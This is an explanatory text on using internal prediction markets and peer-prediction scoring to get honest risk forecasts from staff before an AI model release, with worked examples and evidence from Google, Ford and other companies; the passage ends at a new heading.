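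On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. Google's first internal market worked this way: staff posted offers and software matched them. Even with more than 1,400 traders, some employees wrote trading robots to keep the market active, and one robot took part in about half of all trades. A developer that shows a confidential question to forty people will get far fewer offers. An employee who offers to buy before the test might not find a seller until after it.

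A colleague who does see her offer also has a reason to refuse it, since she may know something the colleague doesn't. Bets between colleagues only move points from one to the other, so anyone who suspects they know less than the other side should stay out. Hanson (2007) remarks in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that it seems irrational for most people to take part in this kind of market.

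An automated market maker solves both problems. It is a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone who accepts it, and raises the price as people buy. On average it loses points to people who know more than the current price reflects. The organiser covers this loss in exchange for the information.

The most common design is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It starts from a proper scoring rule, like the quadratic score described earlier, and lets people take turns at it. Anyone may replace the current probability with their own. They receive the score for their new report minus the score for the report they replaced. In the logarithmic version the score is b ln(r), where r is the probability reported for whatever actually happened and b is a number the organiser chooses. Someone who changes that probability from r₀ to r₁ therefore earns

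b ln(r₁) − b ln(r₀) = b ln(r₁ / r₀).

If ten people trade in turn, the organiser pays once and collects once for each report except the first and the last, so the total bill depends only on the opening and final probabilities, however many people trade in between. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that if only one person trades, the market works as a scoring rule for that person. A thin market therefore still yields one honest forecast.

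Most people find it more natural to buy contracts than to edit a probability, so the software usually runs the same rule through a cost function. Let y be the number of "yes" contracts sold so far and n the number of "no" contracts. The cost function is

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next small fraction of a yes contract is the rate at which C rises as y rises:

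p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The yes price and the no price always add up to 1, so the software can display either as a probability.

Other proper scoring rules can also be turned into market makers. Hanson prefers the logarithmic rule because it keeps bets from changing unrelated prices. Suppose a tester bets that the model will leak private data if the product remembers past conversations. This bet doesn't change the market's probability that the product will have a memory. Hanson proves that no other rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

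### One trade, step by step

If b = 100 and the organiser wants to open the security-test contract at 10%, perhaps because that was the median answer in a survey, the software can start the count at y = 0 and n = 219.7. The two exponentials are then 1 and 9, so the price is 1/10 and C is 100 ln 10, or 230.3 points.

Farah reads the log and now believes 25%. She buys yes contracts until the price reaches her estimate, which takes 109.9 of them. The first exponential rises from 1 to 3, so the price is 3/12, and C rises to 100 ln 12, or 248.5. She pays the difference, 18.2 points. If the model fails the test, her contracts pay 109.9 points, a profit of 91.6. If it passes, she loses the 18.2. By her own estimate she expects to gain

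0.25 × 91.6 − 0.75 × 18.2 ≈ 9.2 points.

She can't raise her expected gain by misstating her view. If she moved the price only to 15% to avoid a fuss, her expected gain would fall to 5.8 points. If she pushed it to 50% to get attention, she would expect to lose 3.8 points. This assumes she trades once and has no other stake in the price.

Moving the probability from 10% to 25% triples the odds, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would, and 109.9 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 3. Under this rule, the net number of contracts a trader buys is always b times the natural logarithm of the factor by which they multiply the odds. The software can't detect whether the next buyer has their own evidence or has only read Farah's notes, so the market relies on buyers to know the difference.

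### Choosing b

The organiser's loss is limited. For a contract that opens at 10% with b = 100, the organiser loses the most, 100 ln 10 or about 230 points, if traders push the price almost to 100% and the model then fails. If they push the price to zero and the model passes, the organiser loses 10.5 points. If 10% was the right opening estimate and the traders always end up certain of the truth, the average loss is 32.5 points. Hanson shows that an organiser who wants to keep the expected loss low should open at the probability they believe.

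The parameter b sets both the size of the subsidy and how easily one person can move the price. The figures below follow from the formulas above for a contract that opens at 10%.

| b | Price after one trader spends 18.2 points on yes | Expected gain from correcting the price to 25%, if 25% is right | Most the organiser can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.5% | 0.9 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 25% | 9.2 points | 230 points |
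| 1,000 | 11.6% | 92.3 points | 2,303 points |

With b = 10, a single employee can easily make a safe model look very risky, and traders earn little by correcting the price. With b = 1,000, the price is steady and accurate traders earn a lot, but Farah would need 182 points to move it to 25%. If the organiser gave everyone 100 points to start with, she couldn't move the price that far, and it would stay too low despite what she knows. A sensible b depends on how many people will trade and how much each can spend, so it helps to simulate a few cases before the market opens.

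### Google's two markets

Google has run two of the largest company prediction markets on record. A group of employees, including Bo Cowgill, started the first, Prophit, in April 2005. Cowgill later studied its records with two outside economists. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covers 270 markets and 70,706 trades up to September 2007.

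Each quarter the organisers posted 25 to 30 questions that would resolve by the end of the quarter, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a project would finish on time. About a third were for fun, such as how critics would rate the next Star Wars film. These did not seem to draw trading away from the serious questions, since volume in the two rose and fell together. Everyone began the quarter with the same sum of play money, and at the end their holdings became raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

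Most Google employees never placed a bet in the company's first market. Of the 6,425 people with an account, 1,463 ever traded. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Dan Schwarz, who later founded the company's second market, puts participation at about 20% of all employees over three years. Cowgill and colleagues give 5.1% of the permanent staff and interns who worked at Google's main sites at any time in their study period. The share depends heavily on whom one counts because Google was hiring so fast.

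The prices were fairly well calibrated. When Cowgill and colleagues sorted the trades into twenty groups by price, contracts in each group paid off roughly as often as the price implied. The large exception was an optimistic bias. In yes-or-no markets where one outcome was clearly better for Google, the contract on that outcome traded at 45.6% on average but paid off only 19.9% of the time (both figures weight trades equally). Markets with five possible outcomes had much less of this bias. Across all the markets with a good and a bad outcome, contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points.

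The optimistic bias was strongest where staff controlled the result. A later analysis, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), found it concentrated in questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. The paper found no significant optimism about demand for Google's products, and traders were, if anything, too pessimistic about outside news. People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. So did new employees, many of them straight from university, who may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts. Mood also affected prices. When Google's shares rose 2% in a day, contracts on good outcomes rose 3 to 4 points, but the effect soon vanished.

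This is a problem for an AI developer, because "Will the model pass its safety tests before the launch date?" is a question about a project finishing on schedule. The bias at Google shrank over time and had nearly disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced traders profited by betting against it, and people who did badly tended to stop trading. But that took over two years and hundreds of questions. A developer that opens its first market a month before a release should expect prices to be closer to Google's early ones and to understate the chance of failure.

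Schwarz launched the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By his account, about 15,000 people, or 8% of employees, had placed a bet by late 2022, and more than 1,000 traded each month. He recalls finding the same good calibration and the same optimism, but gives no figures. In 2022 he also ran a contest on large language models, with questions about Google's own plans, such as whether Gmail would include a language model by the following spring. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realised that executives would rather have had forecasts about their competitors. He concluded that questions about competitors avoid nearly all the office politics of forecasting a company's own progress. However, a release decision depends mostly on questions about the company's own model.

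### Markets against experts

Good calibration doesn't make a market worth running if someone in the company already forecasts just as well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested whether markets did better than existing forecasters at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate that the published version of their paper calls Firm X. They compared the market's mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result) with the forecasters' as a ratio, where a value below 1 means the market did better.

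| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | About 1,460 | 902 | 57 |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
| Market maker | None | Logarithmic rule | Logarithmic rule |
| Market's error divided by experts' error | 0.73 | 0.74 (car sales) | 0.92 and 0.91 (two kinds of question) |

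The Ford comparison is the most demanding because the market competed with specialists, whom Ford employs to forecast weekly sales because its factories plan around the numbers. The market covered six vehicle lines for 13 weeks, and its typical error was about 14% smaller than the specialists' (the square root of 0.74 is 0.86). With only 78 forecasts, a difference this large could be luck (p = 0.104). The results at Google and Firm X are much stronger statistically, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Those "expert forecasts" came from employees whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and they may not have tried as hard as professional forecasters.

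Ford also ran a market that went badly, in which staff bet on whether proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Every contract opened at 50%, and most contracts that traded below 70% were priced far too high. Features that divided the staff seem never to have reached the required level. The opening price can't be the only cause, since the error persisted after a hundred trades. Ford changed the format after about two weeks, so nobody knows whether its traders would have learned to correct the error.

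The published version of *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) still reports the main result, that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than experts' forecasts. Its abstract now mentions optimism only at Google, while the draft also named Ford. Cowgill helped create one of the markets the paper evaluates, though he did so years before he became an economist.

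There is less evidence from other companies. According to Hanson, sales markets that Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official forecast six times out of eight. Markets with an even chance of beating each forecast would do at least that well about 14% of the time. Benjamin Gillen, Plott and Matthew Shum ran a larger sales experiment at Intel, with 46 combinations of product and period. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe it as similar in scale to Ford's sales market, but they don't report how accurate the Intel experiment was.

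They cite Gerhard Ortner's 1998 study of markets at Siemens on project deadlines, the kind of question closest to a model launch. Their information about other companies' markets, including Microsoft's on deadlines, comes from public remarks and interviews. These anecdotal accounts show that the companies tried such markets, but give little evidence of whether the prices were accurate.

### Anthropic's market

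According to Schwarz, Keri Warr of Anthropic's technical staff announced at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in the summer of 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". One attendee's notes from 8 June, published on kb.iter.ca (2024), list Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and internal prediction markets, followed by a warning that too much gamification can distract people from important work. The notes are brief, and the warning may not have been about Anthropic's market.

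Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from its internal prediction market. The company has not said how many people trade, what they trade on or how accurate the prices have been, and it is unclear whether the market still exists. When the company explained its decisions on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the staff evidence it described came from surveys and interviews.

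### Why rare harms are different

The companies in this record forecast sales, deadlines, user numbers and commodity prices. Such outcomes are easier to forecast because they occur often, are known soon, and seldom have probabilities close to zero. A developer that wants to know whether a release will contribute to a serious cyberattack has none of these advantages.

The good markets worked well because they produced results often. At Firm X, most questions resolved within a month, and the average participant made 220 trades over nearly five years. When the questions are about rare harms, traders and the organiser get almost no feedback. As an invented example, suppose a market prices 100 unrelated harms at 1% each when the true probability of each is 3%. There is a 19% chance that at most one of them will occur, and the prices would then look accurate.

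*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains how a long wait for resolution can also distort prices. If a contract trades at 5% and resolves in two years, a trader who puts the probability at 9% can buy a hundred contracts for 5 points and expect to gain 4, a return of 80%. A trader who puts it at 1% must tie up 95 points to bet against the event for the same expected gain, a return of about 4%. The second trader will probably use the points elsewhere, so the price stays too high.

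Maresca reports that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events in real-money data from the public exchange Intrade. In Maresca's own experiment, extending the wait from four days to two years moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest on open positions removed most of the loss of accuracy. The traders in that experiment were language models, so it is weak evidence about how employees would behave. A company using play money can more simply give people a separate allowance of points for each long-running question, so that they have no better use for those points.

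An error of 3 percentage points hardly matters at 50%, but it turns a 1% risk into 4%. The organiser can't correct low prices by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the known errors run in both directions. Long waits push low prices up. At both Google and Firm X, however, contracts priced below 20% were slightly underpriced, and optimism lowers the price of a contract on an unwelcome event further. Hanson also notes that a bet reveals a person's probability only if a point is worth the same to them whatever happens. An employee who thinks a catastrophe would destroy the company may not care about winning the raffle afterwards, and so will pay less for the contract than their belief implies.

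The reward for good information also shrinks when the price is close to zero. Farah's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3 and earned her an expected 9.2 points when the price was 10%. If the price had been 1%, she would have used the same evidence to move it to 2.9%, and her expected reward would have been about 1.25 points. The organiser could restore the old reward by raising b to about 740, but the company could then lose up to about 3,400 points.

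A market is therefore more useful for events related to a rare harm than for the harm itself. Before a release, a developer could open contracts on whether outside testers will break the model's safeguards by Friday, whether internal monitoring will log more than five serious incidents in the next two weeks, and whether the company will withdraw the model within a month of launch. In the GPT-4o case, a withdrawal contract would have resolved within days. Traders get practice from these questions, and the organiser gets a record to check. Someone still has to judge, without help from the market, what a 30% chance of broken safeguards implies about real attacks. Trades on withdrawal also have to be conditional on release, in case the company decides not to launch.

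### Choices for the organiser

**Play money or prizes.** All three companies in the table got useful forecasts for very little money, and Firm X paid nothing. How the organiser awards the prizes probably matters more than their size. Google and Ford gave out raffle tickets in proportion to play money, so every extra point was worth about the same to everybody. If only the top trader wins a prize, someone in fortieth place gains nothing from sensible bets, and their best chance of winning is to stake everything on an unlikely event. In a market about risks, such bets would inflate the prices the company cares about. Leaderboards can have the same effect, though Firm X publicised its best traders and its prices had hardly any bias. Larger prizes also raise legal problems, and Ford couldn't offer any to participants outside the United States.

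**Visible or hidden prices.** Google showed its prices on the home page of its internal website, partly to remind staff of the company's goals. Traders have to see a price to learn from one another, but they can also copy it, and people at Google who sat within a few feet of each other already tended to make the same bets. One compromise is to ask each person for an estimate before the software shows the price, and to keep those estimates as a survey.

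The developer must also decide whether people outside the market should see the price. Before Gleangen, Schwarz built a prototype at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which engineers forecast the company's safety metrics. A vice president told him that the forecasts would help divisions share these metrics, and that his own division was trying to restrict such information. An AI developer that keeps its teams' work secret from one another will face the same objection, since even the wording of a contract can reveal confidential information.

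A market price can also legally be inside information. Google ran no markets on the figures most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue. The danger has grown now that anyone can bet on company news on public exchanges. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer over bets allegedly based on confidential company data, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. An internal price that suddenly implied a cancelled launch would be just as useful for such bets. A developer should therefore treat the price of such a contract like the test results themselves, listing who can see it and banning outside bets on the same events.

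**Who may trade.** An open market attracts people who like markets. At Google, 12% of traders were on the company's poker mailing list, compared with 3% of all staff. Programmers were heavily overrepresented, and sales staff were heavily underrepresented. This did little harm when the question was about software deadlines, but in a release decision it could leave out the product and support staff who know what customers are doing with the model.

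Firm X chose its traders by hand for their expertise, and 57 of the 58 people it invited took part. This is probably the better example to follow before a release, since the automated market maker removes the need for many traders. For each source on the list of evidence they drew up for the survey, the organisers can invite at least one person who has seen it first-hand. They should then check the trading records before anyone relies on the price. If Goran, the only person who knows the customers' plans, never placed a bet, the price doesn't reflect what he knows, however many others have traded.

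## Paying for honest reports when no outcome will settle them

A market can pay its traders only once an event settles the question, and some of the most important questions before a release have no such event. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's safeguards against misuse are adequate. If a month passes without a reported attack, the safeguards may have held, nobody may have tried to get past them, or someone may have succeeded without the company noticing.

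Peer prediction uses another person's report in place of the missing outcome. The idea comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005). In a 2004 draft, Miller and colleagues describe the method as useful when there is no objective outcome, when only insiders can see the outcome, when it comes too late to motivate anyone, or when it depends on the reports themselves. Their example of the last case is an admissions committee member who can veto applicants, so her negative ratings always agree with the result. A safety reviewer whose warning can stop a launch is in much the same position.

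### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious approach is to ask two people the same question and pay them when their answers match. Suppose Dara and Eli, the testers in the invented team, separately read the same conversations with the model and flag any in which the safeguards let something dangerous through. In this example, 20% of the conversations are risky. Each tester flags a risky conversation 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and their signals are conditionally independent. The chance that both flag a conversation is

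0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.136,

and the chance that neither does is

0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.656.

Honest testers therefore agree on 79.2% of conversations, while testers who never flag anything agree on all of them without needing to read any.

Testers can still have a reason to report honestly here if each trusts the other to do the same. Each flags 24% of conversations and both flag 13.6%, so when Dara finds a problem, the chance that Eli has flagged it too is 0.136/0.24, or 57%. She therefore earns slightly more by flagging it. But if only 5% of conversations are risky, that chance falls to 31%, and Dara earns more by keeping quiet even when she knows that Eli is honest.

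*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that paying people for agreement encourages honest reports only if anyone who holds a given answer thinks the other person is more likely to hold that same answer than any different one. People who find a rare danger usually expect that others have missed it, so paying for agreement is least reliable for the reports a developer most needs.

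### Scoring a forecast of the other person

Miller and colleagues pay Dara for how well her report predicts Eli's, which is different from paying her to match it. In the example with 5% risky conversations, it works like this:

1. The company uses past reviews to estimate how common risky conversations are and how often testers flag risky and safe ones.
2. Dara reports what she found. She doesn't have to state any probabilities.
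3. The company turns her report into a probability that Eli will flag the same conversation. This is 31% if she flagged it and 11% if she didn't.
4. The company then looks at Eli's report and applies a proper scoring rule to that probability, as if his report were the outcome.

If Dara found a problem, then under the logarithmic rule (with b = 1) she expects −0.62 for flagging it and −0.76 for keeping quiet. Flagging is better for her even though Eli will probably disagree, because her flag leads the company to the right forecast of what he will do, and she is paid for that forecast.

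The company can add a constant so that no payment is negative. It can also multiply all the scores to make careful reading worth the effort, or to outweigh a conflict of interest. If Dara thought a flag would lose her goodwill with her manager worth 10 points, the company would have to multiply the scores by about 70.

Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to report dishonestly, but another equilibrium may pay more. If Dara and Eli both never flag anything, each scores −0.11 per conversation, while an honest pair averages −0.38. Silence scores better because the company is paying for a forecast of Eli's report, which is easiest to forecast when he never flags anything.

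The method also depends on the prior. Suppose the company still assumes that 20% of conversations are risky, because that was the rate for its last model, but both testers know that the rate is now 5%. The company will turn a flag into a forecast of 57% and silence into a forecast of 14%. When Dara finds a problem, she expects −0.75 for flagging it and −0.71 for keeping quiet, so she has a reason to hide it. Asking reviewers for their own priors before they see the item, as Miller and colleagues suggest, would fix this. But with a new kind of model, the testers may not have good priors either.

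### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) found a way to score people without knowing the prior. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted.

Suppose a company asks a large group of staff whether the safeguards are adequate and what share of the group will say no. Everyone predicts 15%, but 30% say no. In the usual form of the score, each person receives the logarithm of the actual share who gave their answer divided by the predicted share. Those who said no get ln(30/15), or 0.69, and those who said yes get ln(70/85), or −0.19, so the people who said no score higher even though they are in the minority. A separate payment for accurate predictions gives staff a reason to predict carefully.

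Answering honestly pays more because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence of what others have experienced. In the example with 20% risky conversations, a tester who has found a problem expects 57% of other testers to find it, while one who has found nothing expects only 14% to find it. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the method's guarantee requires the number of respondents to grow without limit. A later version works for small groups, but it lets people earn the maximum payment by all giving the same answer without looking into the question.

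The scoring also doesn't help someone who knows something that nobody else does. Suppose only Farah has read the incident log, and she is the only one of 40 employees who says that the safeguards are inadequate. If staff predicted that 5% would say so, the actual share of 2.5% is half the prediction, so her correct warning scores −0.69. Everyone else scores slightly above zero. Farah can foresee this because she knows that nobody else has read the log.

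This problem affects all peer prediction methods. They detect information through its relation to what other people report, so they can't measure the value of a fact that isn't reflected in anyone else's answers. If the company wants to pay for answers this way, it must therefore ask two people about each source of evidence, as is good survey practice.

### Comparing many similar items

On a single question, nobody can tell whether two people agree because they both did the work or because neither did. Dasgupta and Ghosh separate these cases by using many questions. For each conversation that Dara and Eli have both read, Dara gets a point if their reports agree. The company then picks one conversation that only Dara has read and another that only Eli has read. If their reports on these two match, Dara loses a point.

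Honest testers agree on the same conversation 79.2% of the time. On two different conversations, their reports match only by chance, with probability

0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635.

The expected score is the difference, about 0.157. Testers who never flag anything always gain a point and then lose it, so they score 0. Testers who flag at random also score 0 on average.

The company doesn't need to know the prior, and the testers don't have to predict anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that people who make an effort are right at least half the time.

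*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended this to questions with several possible answers. Suppose testers can report no problem, a minor problem or a severe one. For each pair of answers, the company works out whether two testers give them for the same conversation more often than they would by chance. If so, the pair counts as agreement, even when one tester said "minor" and the other said "severe". Honest reporting then pays at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than answering without looking at the conversation. With enough reports, the company can learn from them which pairs count, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

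According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly the best choice if each answer has a different pattern of agreement with the other tester's answers. But "minor" and "severe" may well have the same pattern, because when one tester reports either, the other becomes more likely to report both and less likely to report "no problem". In that case, Dara loses nothing by calling a severe problem minor, so the payment gives her a reason to look for problems but not to report their severity honestly.

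### How many items, and how much luck

The payments in the Dasgupta and Ghosh method are noisy. Each conversation earns Dara −1, 0 or 1, but her average is only 0.157. If the company scores her on ten conversations, each with its own comparison pair, she has a 29% chance of ending up with zero or less despite honest work. With 100 conversations, the chance is under 1%. The problem is worse when risks are rare, because honest testers earn less on average, only about 0.047 per conversation if 5% of conversations are risky.

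Noise matters more if the company pays a bonus only to people who reach a certain score. The usual proofs show that honesty maximises the expected score, so they apply only to people for whom every extra point is worth the same. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they examined keeps honest reporting in people's interest under all such pay schemes without strong assumptions.

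Their example is a method that divides the payment for agreement by how common the answer is, so agreeing on a rare answer pays more. In Dara and Eli's case, where 20% of conversations are risky, an honest tester earns an average of 1.43 per conversation and a tester who flags everything earns 1. But the highest payment is for agreeing on a flag. If the other tester is honest, an honest tester gets that payment 13.6% of the time and one who flags everything gets it 24% of the time. If the company gave a bonus only for the highest payment, testers would therefore earn more bonuses by flagging everything than by reporting honestly.

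The company can fix this with a lottery that turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, much as Google did when it converted play money into raffle tickets. Anyone who prefers winning to losing then wants the highest expected score. But the lottery makes who gets paid depend even more on luck. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each group.

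They also propose fixing the number of flags in advance. If a tester flags too few conversations, the software randomly flags some of the others before comparing the reports, so nobody gains by overusing the common answer. In their tests on yes-or-no questions, this usually rewarded effort more reliably than the alternatives with the same guarantee. A developer that tried it would have to keep the original reports for the safety review and use the altered ones only to calculate pay.

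Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, asked how few shared items are enough when the company knows nothing about how two people's answers are related. They studied payments that never reward people for blurring what they saw and that average zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated. With three or fewer items, the only such payment is zero. With four or five yes-or-no items, there is exactly one nonzero payment, apart from changes of scale, and with six or more there are others. They also found the lowest-variance version of that payment for a fixed number of items, and showed that letting the number vary can reduce the variance further.

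These small numbers are enough only to get the average payment right. A company needs many more items for individual payments to reflect individual work. It can't use this approach for a single question, such as whether to release the model, unless it can break the question into many similar ones.

### What a company does to the assumptions

The multi-item methods assume that the items are alike apart from what the testers find in them. Suppose half the conversations are about hacking and half are about cooking. If Dara and Eli flag every hacking conversation without reading further, their reports always match on the same conversation and match half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5, over three times what honest testers score. The company should at least score each type of conversation separately.

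Conditional independence is harder to arrange. If Dara and Eli have both read an evaluation summary that missed a problem, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the company will pay them for agreeing on it. Shared evidence makes a combined probability look better supported than it is, and here it also changes what people want to report. If Dara has seen one alarming conversation but knows that Eli relies on the summary, the summary is a better guide to his report than her own experience, so she earns more by repeating the summary.

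A different failure occurs with complementary facts, which together reveal much more about a risk than their separate effects suggest. In the earlier example of a reward signal and a memory feature that cause harm only together, the two conditions are unrelated, so a report about one doesn't help predict a report about the other. If the company scores a training engineer's report against a product manager's, the engineer will earn the same for honesty as for a random answer.

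### Cheap signals

Dara and Eli could also coordinate without discussing it. Suppose an internal dashboard marks 24% of the conversations in red because they are unusually long, but length is unrelated to risk. If both testers flag only the red ones, their reports always match on the same conversation and match 63.5% of the time on different ones. Each tester earns about 0.365, more than twice what honest testers earn.

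| What both testers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they find | 79.2% | 63.5% | 0.157 |
| Never flag anything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 24% at random, separately | 63.5% | 63.5% | 0 |
| Copy the dashboard | 100% | 63.5% | 0.365 |

The red mark is easy to observe, so respondents can agree on it without examining the matter they were asked about. Better testers wouldn't solve the problem. If both testers identified the risky conversations perfectly, they would flag 20% of all conversations and earn 0.32, less than they would get from the dashboard. Reporting a mark that appeared on half the conversations would earn them 0.5. For people who always agree, this score is highest when they flag half the items, so it rewards agreement on common features more than agreement on rare dangers.

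Once both copy the dashboard, each also earns less by stopping alone. If Dara reads every conversation carefully while Eli keeps copying, her reports are unrelated to his and she earns 0 on average.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this is a general problem. Earlier proofs that honest reporting earns the most assumed that each person sees only one signal about each item. But a student grading another student's essay can also see at a glance how long it is and whether it has grammatical mistakes. The paper considers methods that work for any group of three or more and don't require knowing how the signals are distributed. For every such method, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful work takes effort and glancing takes none, there are situations in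 which everyone prefers to report what they can see at a glance.

Their explanation is that the method has no way to identify which signal it is rewarding. The theorem doesn't establish how often people will coordinate on the wrong signal. Strangers who work online may need some luck to do so, but staff who share an office, a dashboard and a sense of what management hopes to hear can do it easily.

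### Checking some of the answers

A company can avoid the problem by checking some of the reports itself. In the system that Gao and colleagues recommend, a trusted evaluator examines a random share of the items. The company pays reviewers for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and pays a fixed amount for the rest. It never compares reviewers with each other, so Dara's pay doesn't depend on what Eli does.

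The share of items to check has to be large enough to make careful work worthwhile:

minimum share = cost of effort per item ÷ extra reward from a check for careful work.

Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, and the company uses the same kind of score as before, multiplied by 100. An honest tester agrees with the evaluator on 88% of conversations and would match on 65.6% of unrelated pairs, so she earns an average of 22.4 points per checked conversation. Copying the dashboard earns nothing, because its red marks are unrelated to risk. If she values the effort of careful reading at 2 points per conversation, the company has to check at least 2/22.4 of the conversations, or about 9%, which is 36 out of 400.

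If the dashboard also picks up some real problems, the company has to check more. If copying the dashboard earns 12.4 points per check, for example, careful work earns only 10 points more than copying, and the share the company must check rises to 20%. The company can lower that share by paying more for each check.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale they would need. Their own method also benefits from a few trustworthy people. They proved that if every item has some chance, however small, of going to a reliable reviewer who always reports honestly, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. However, that result assumes there are no signals that take little effort to get. In the dashboard example, Dara would stop copying only if she believed there was at least a 70% chance that Eli was such a reviewer.

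Gao and colleagues show that if a company is going to check some items anyway, adding peer prediction for the rest doesn't help. For every peer-prediction method they knew of, the combined system needed at least as many checks as one that paid a fixed amount for unchecked items, and it gave a weaker guarantee. This is because a group that has settled on a low-effort signal is harder to shift to honest reporting than a single person who only has to think about the next check.

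Checks work well for questions such as whether a particular conversation contains dangerous instructions. The company can have an expert spend an hour on each sampled conversation, or plant conversations whose contents it already knows. It should choose the sample after the reports come in, or make the planted conversations impossible to recognise. Checks work less well for judging whether the safeguards as a whole are adequate, because the trusted evaluator can only offer an opinion on that. If the evaluator overlooks some kind of problem, everyone else will learn to overlook it too, because their pay depends on agreeing with the evaluator. A tester who finds something the evaluator would miss needs a separate way to report it that doesn't affect her pay.

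### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a later report in place of both the outcome and the trusted evaluator. People take turns reporting a probability, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the software has a small, fixed chance of closing the market. When it closes, a contract that would normally pay 1 point or nothing instead pays the last probability reported, so it pays 0.40 points if the last report is 40%.

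In the earlier market on a security test, Farah read the incident log and spent 18.2 points on 109.9 contracts, which moved the price from 10% to 25%. Suppose she makes the same trade in a market on whether the safeguards are inadequate. If the last person reports 40%, her contracts pay 43.9 points and she gains 25.7. If the last person ignores her evidence and returns to 10%, she loses 7.2.

The last person sees everyone's reports and adds evidence of their own, so their estimate should be better than Farah's. But Farah's report also influences it, and she might exaggerate to move the final estimate closer to hers. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people with independent evidence report after her that her report has little effect on the final estimate. People who report too close to the end receive a flat fee.

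Their formula gives a number of later reports that guarantees that honesty is the best choice. If everyone's evidence is as good as Dara and Eli's, that number is ten. For testers who raise an alarm 60% of the time when a model is harmful and 20% of the time when it isn't, it is 23. A smaller number may be enough in practice, but few companies will have 23 people with separate evidence about one safeguard. The random closing also wastes some markets. If the organisers want 30 scored reports on average and ten flat fees, they close the market with probability 1/40 after each report, and there is a 22% chance that it closes within the first ten reports and nobody receives a scored payment.

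The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and that signals are conditionally independent. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. If all traders repeat the opening price, they earn nothing, which is an improvement on paying for agreement. But a rumour can probably still cause the same problem as the dashboard. If everyone has heard that the safety team is satisfied, the first trader to move the price to match the rumour will profit, as long as the last trader believes it too.

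*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of settling an ordinary prediction market on its own final price, arguing that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value behind it. One prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate was settled this way because the replications took too long, and it got 75% of the results right. The paper does not accept this as a success for the method, because the traders had expected real results to settle the market. Their accuracy does not show how they would have behaved if they had expected it to settle on the final price. The review treats the design by Srinivasan and colleagues as a form of peer prediction, and the design's rules on timing answer part of the objection. Nobody had tested the design on people when Srinivasan and colleagues published it, and they called such tests the most important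 next step.

They also suggest having trusted people make the final estimates in the market, which seems the most practical version for a developer. A panel of outside experts with full access to the evidence could make these estimates, and staff would earn points for predicting them. The panel members would need evidence of their own, because if they saw only the price history, staff would have a reason to guess how the panel reacts to prices.

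### What happens with real people

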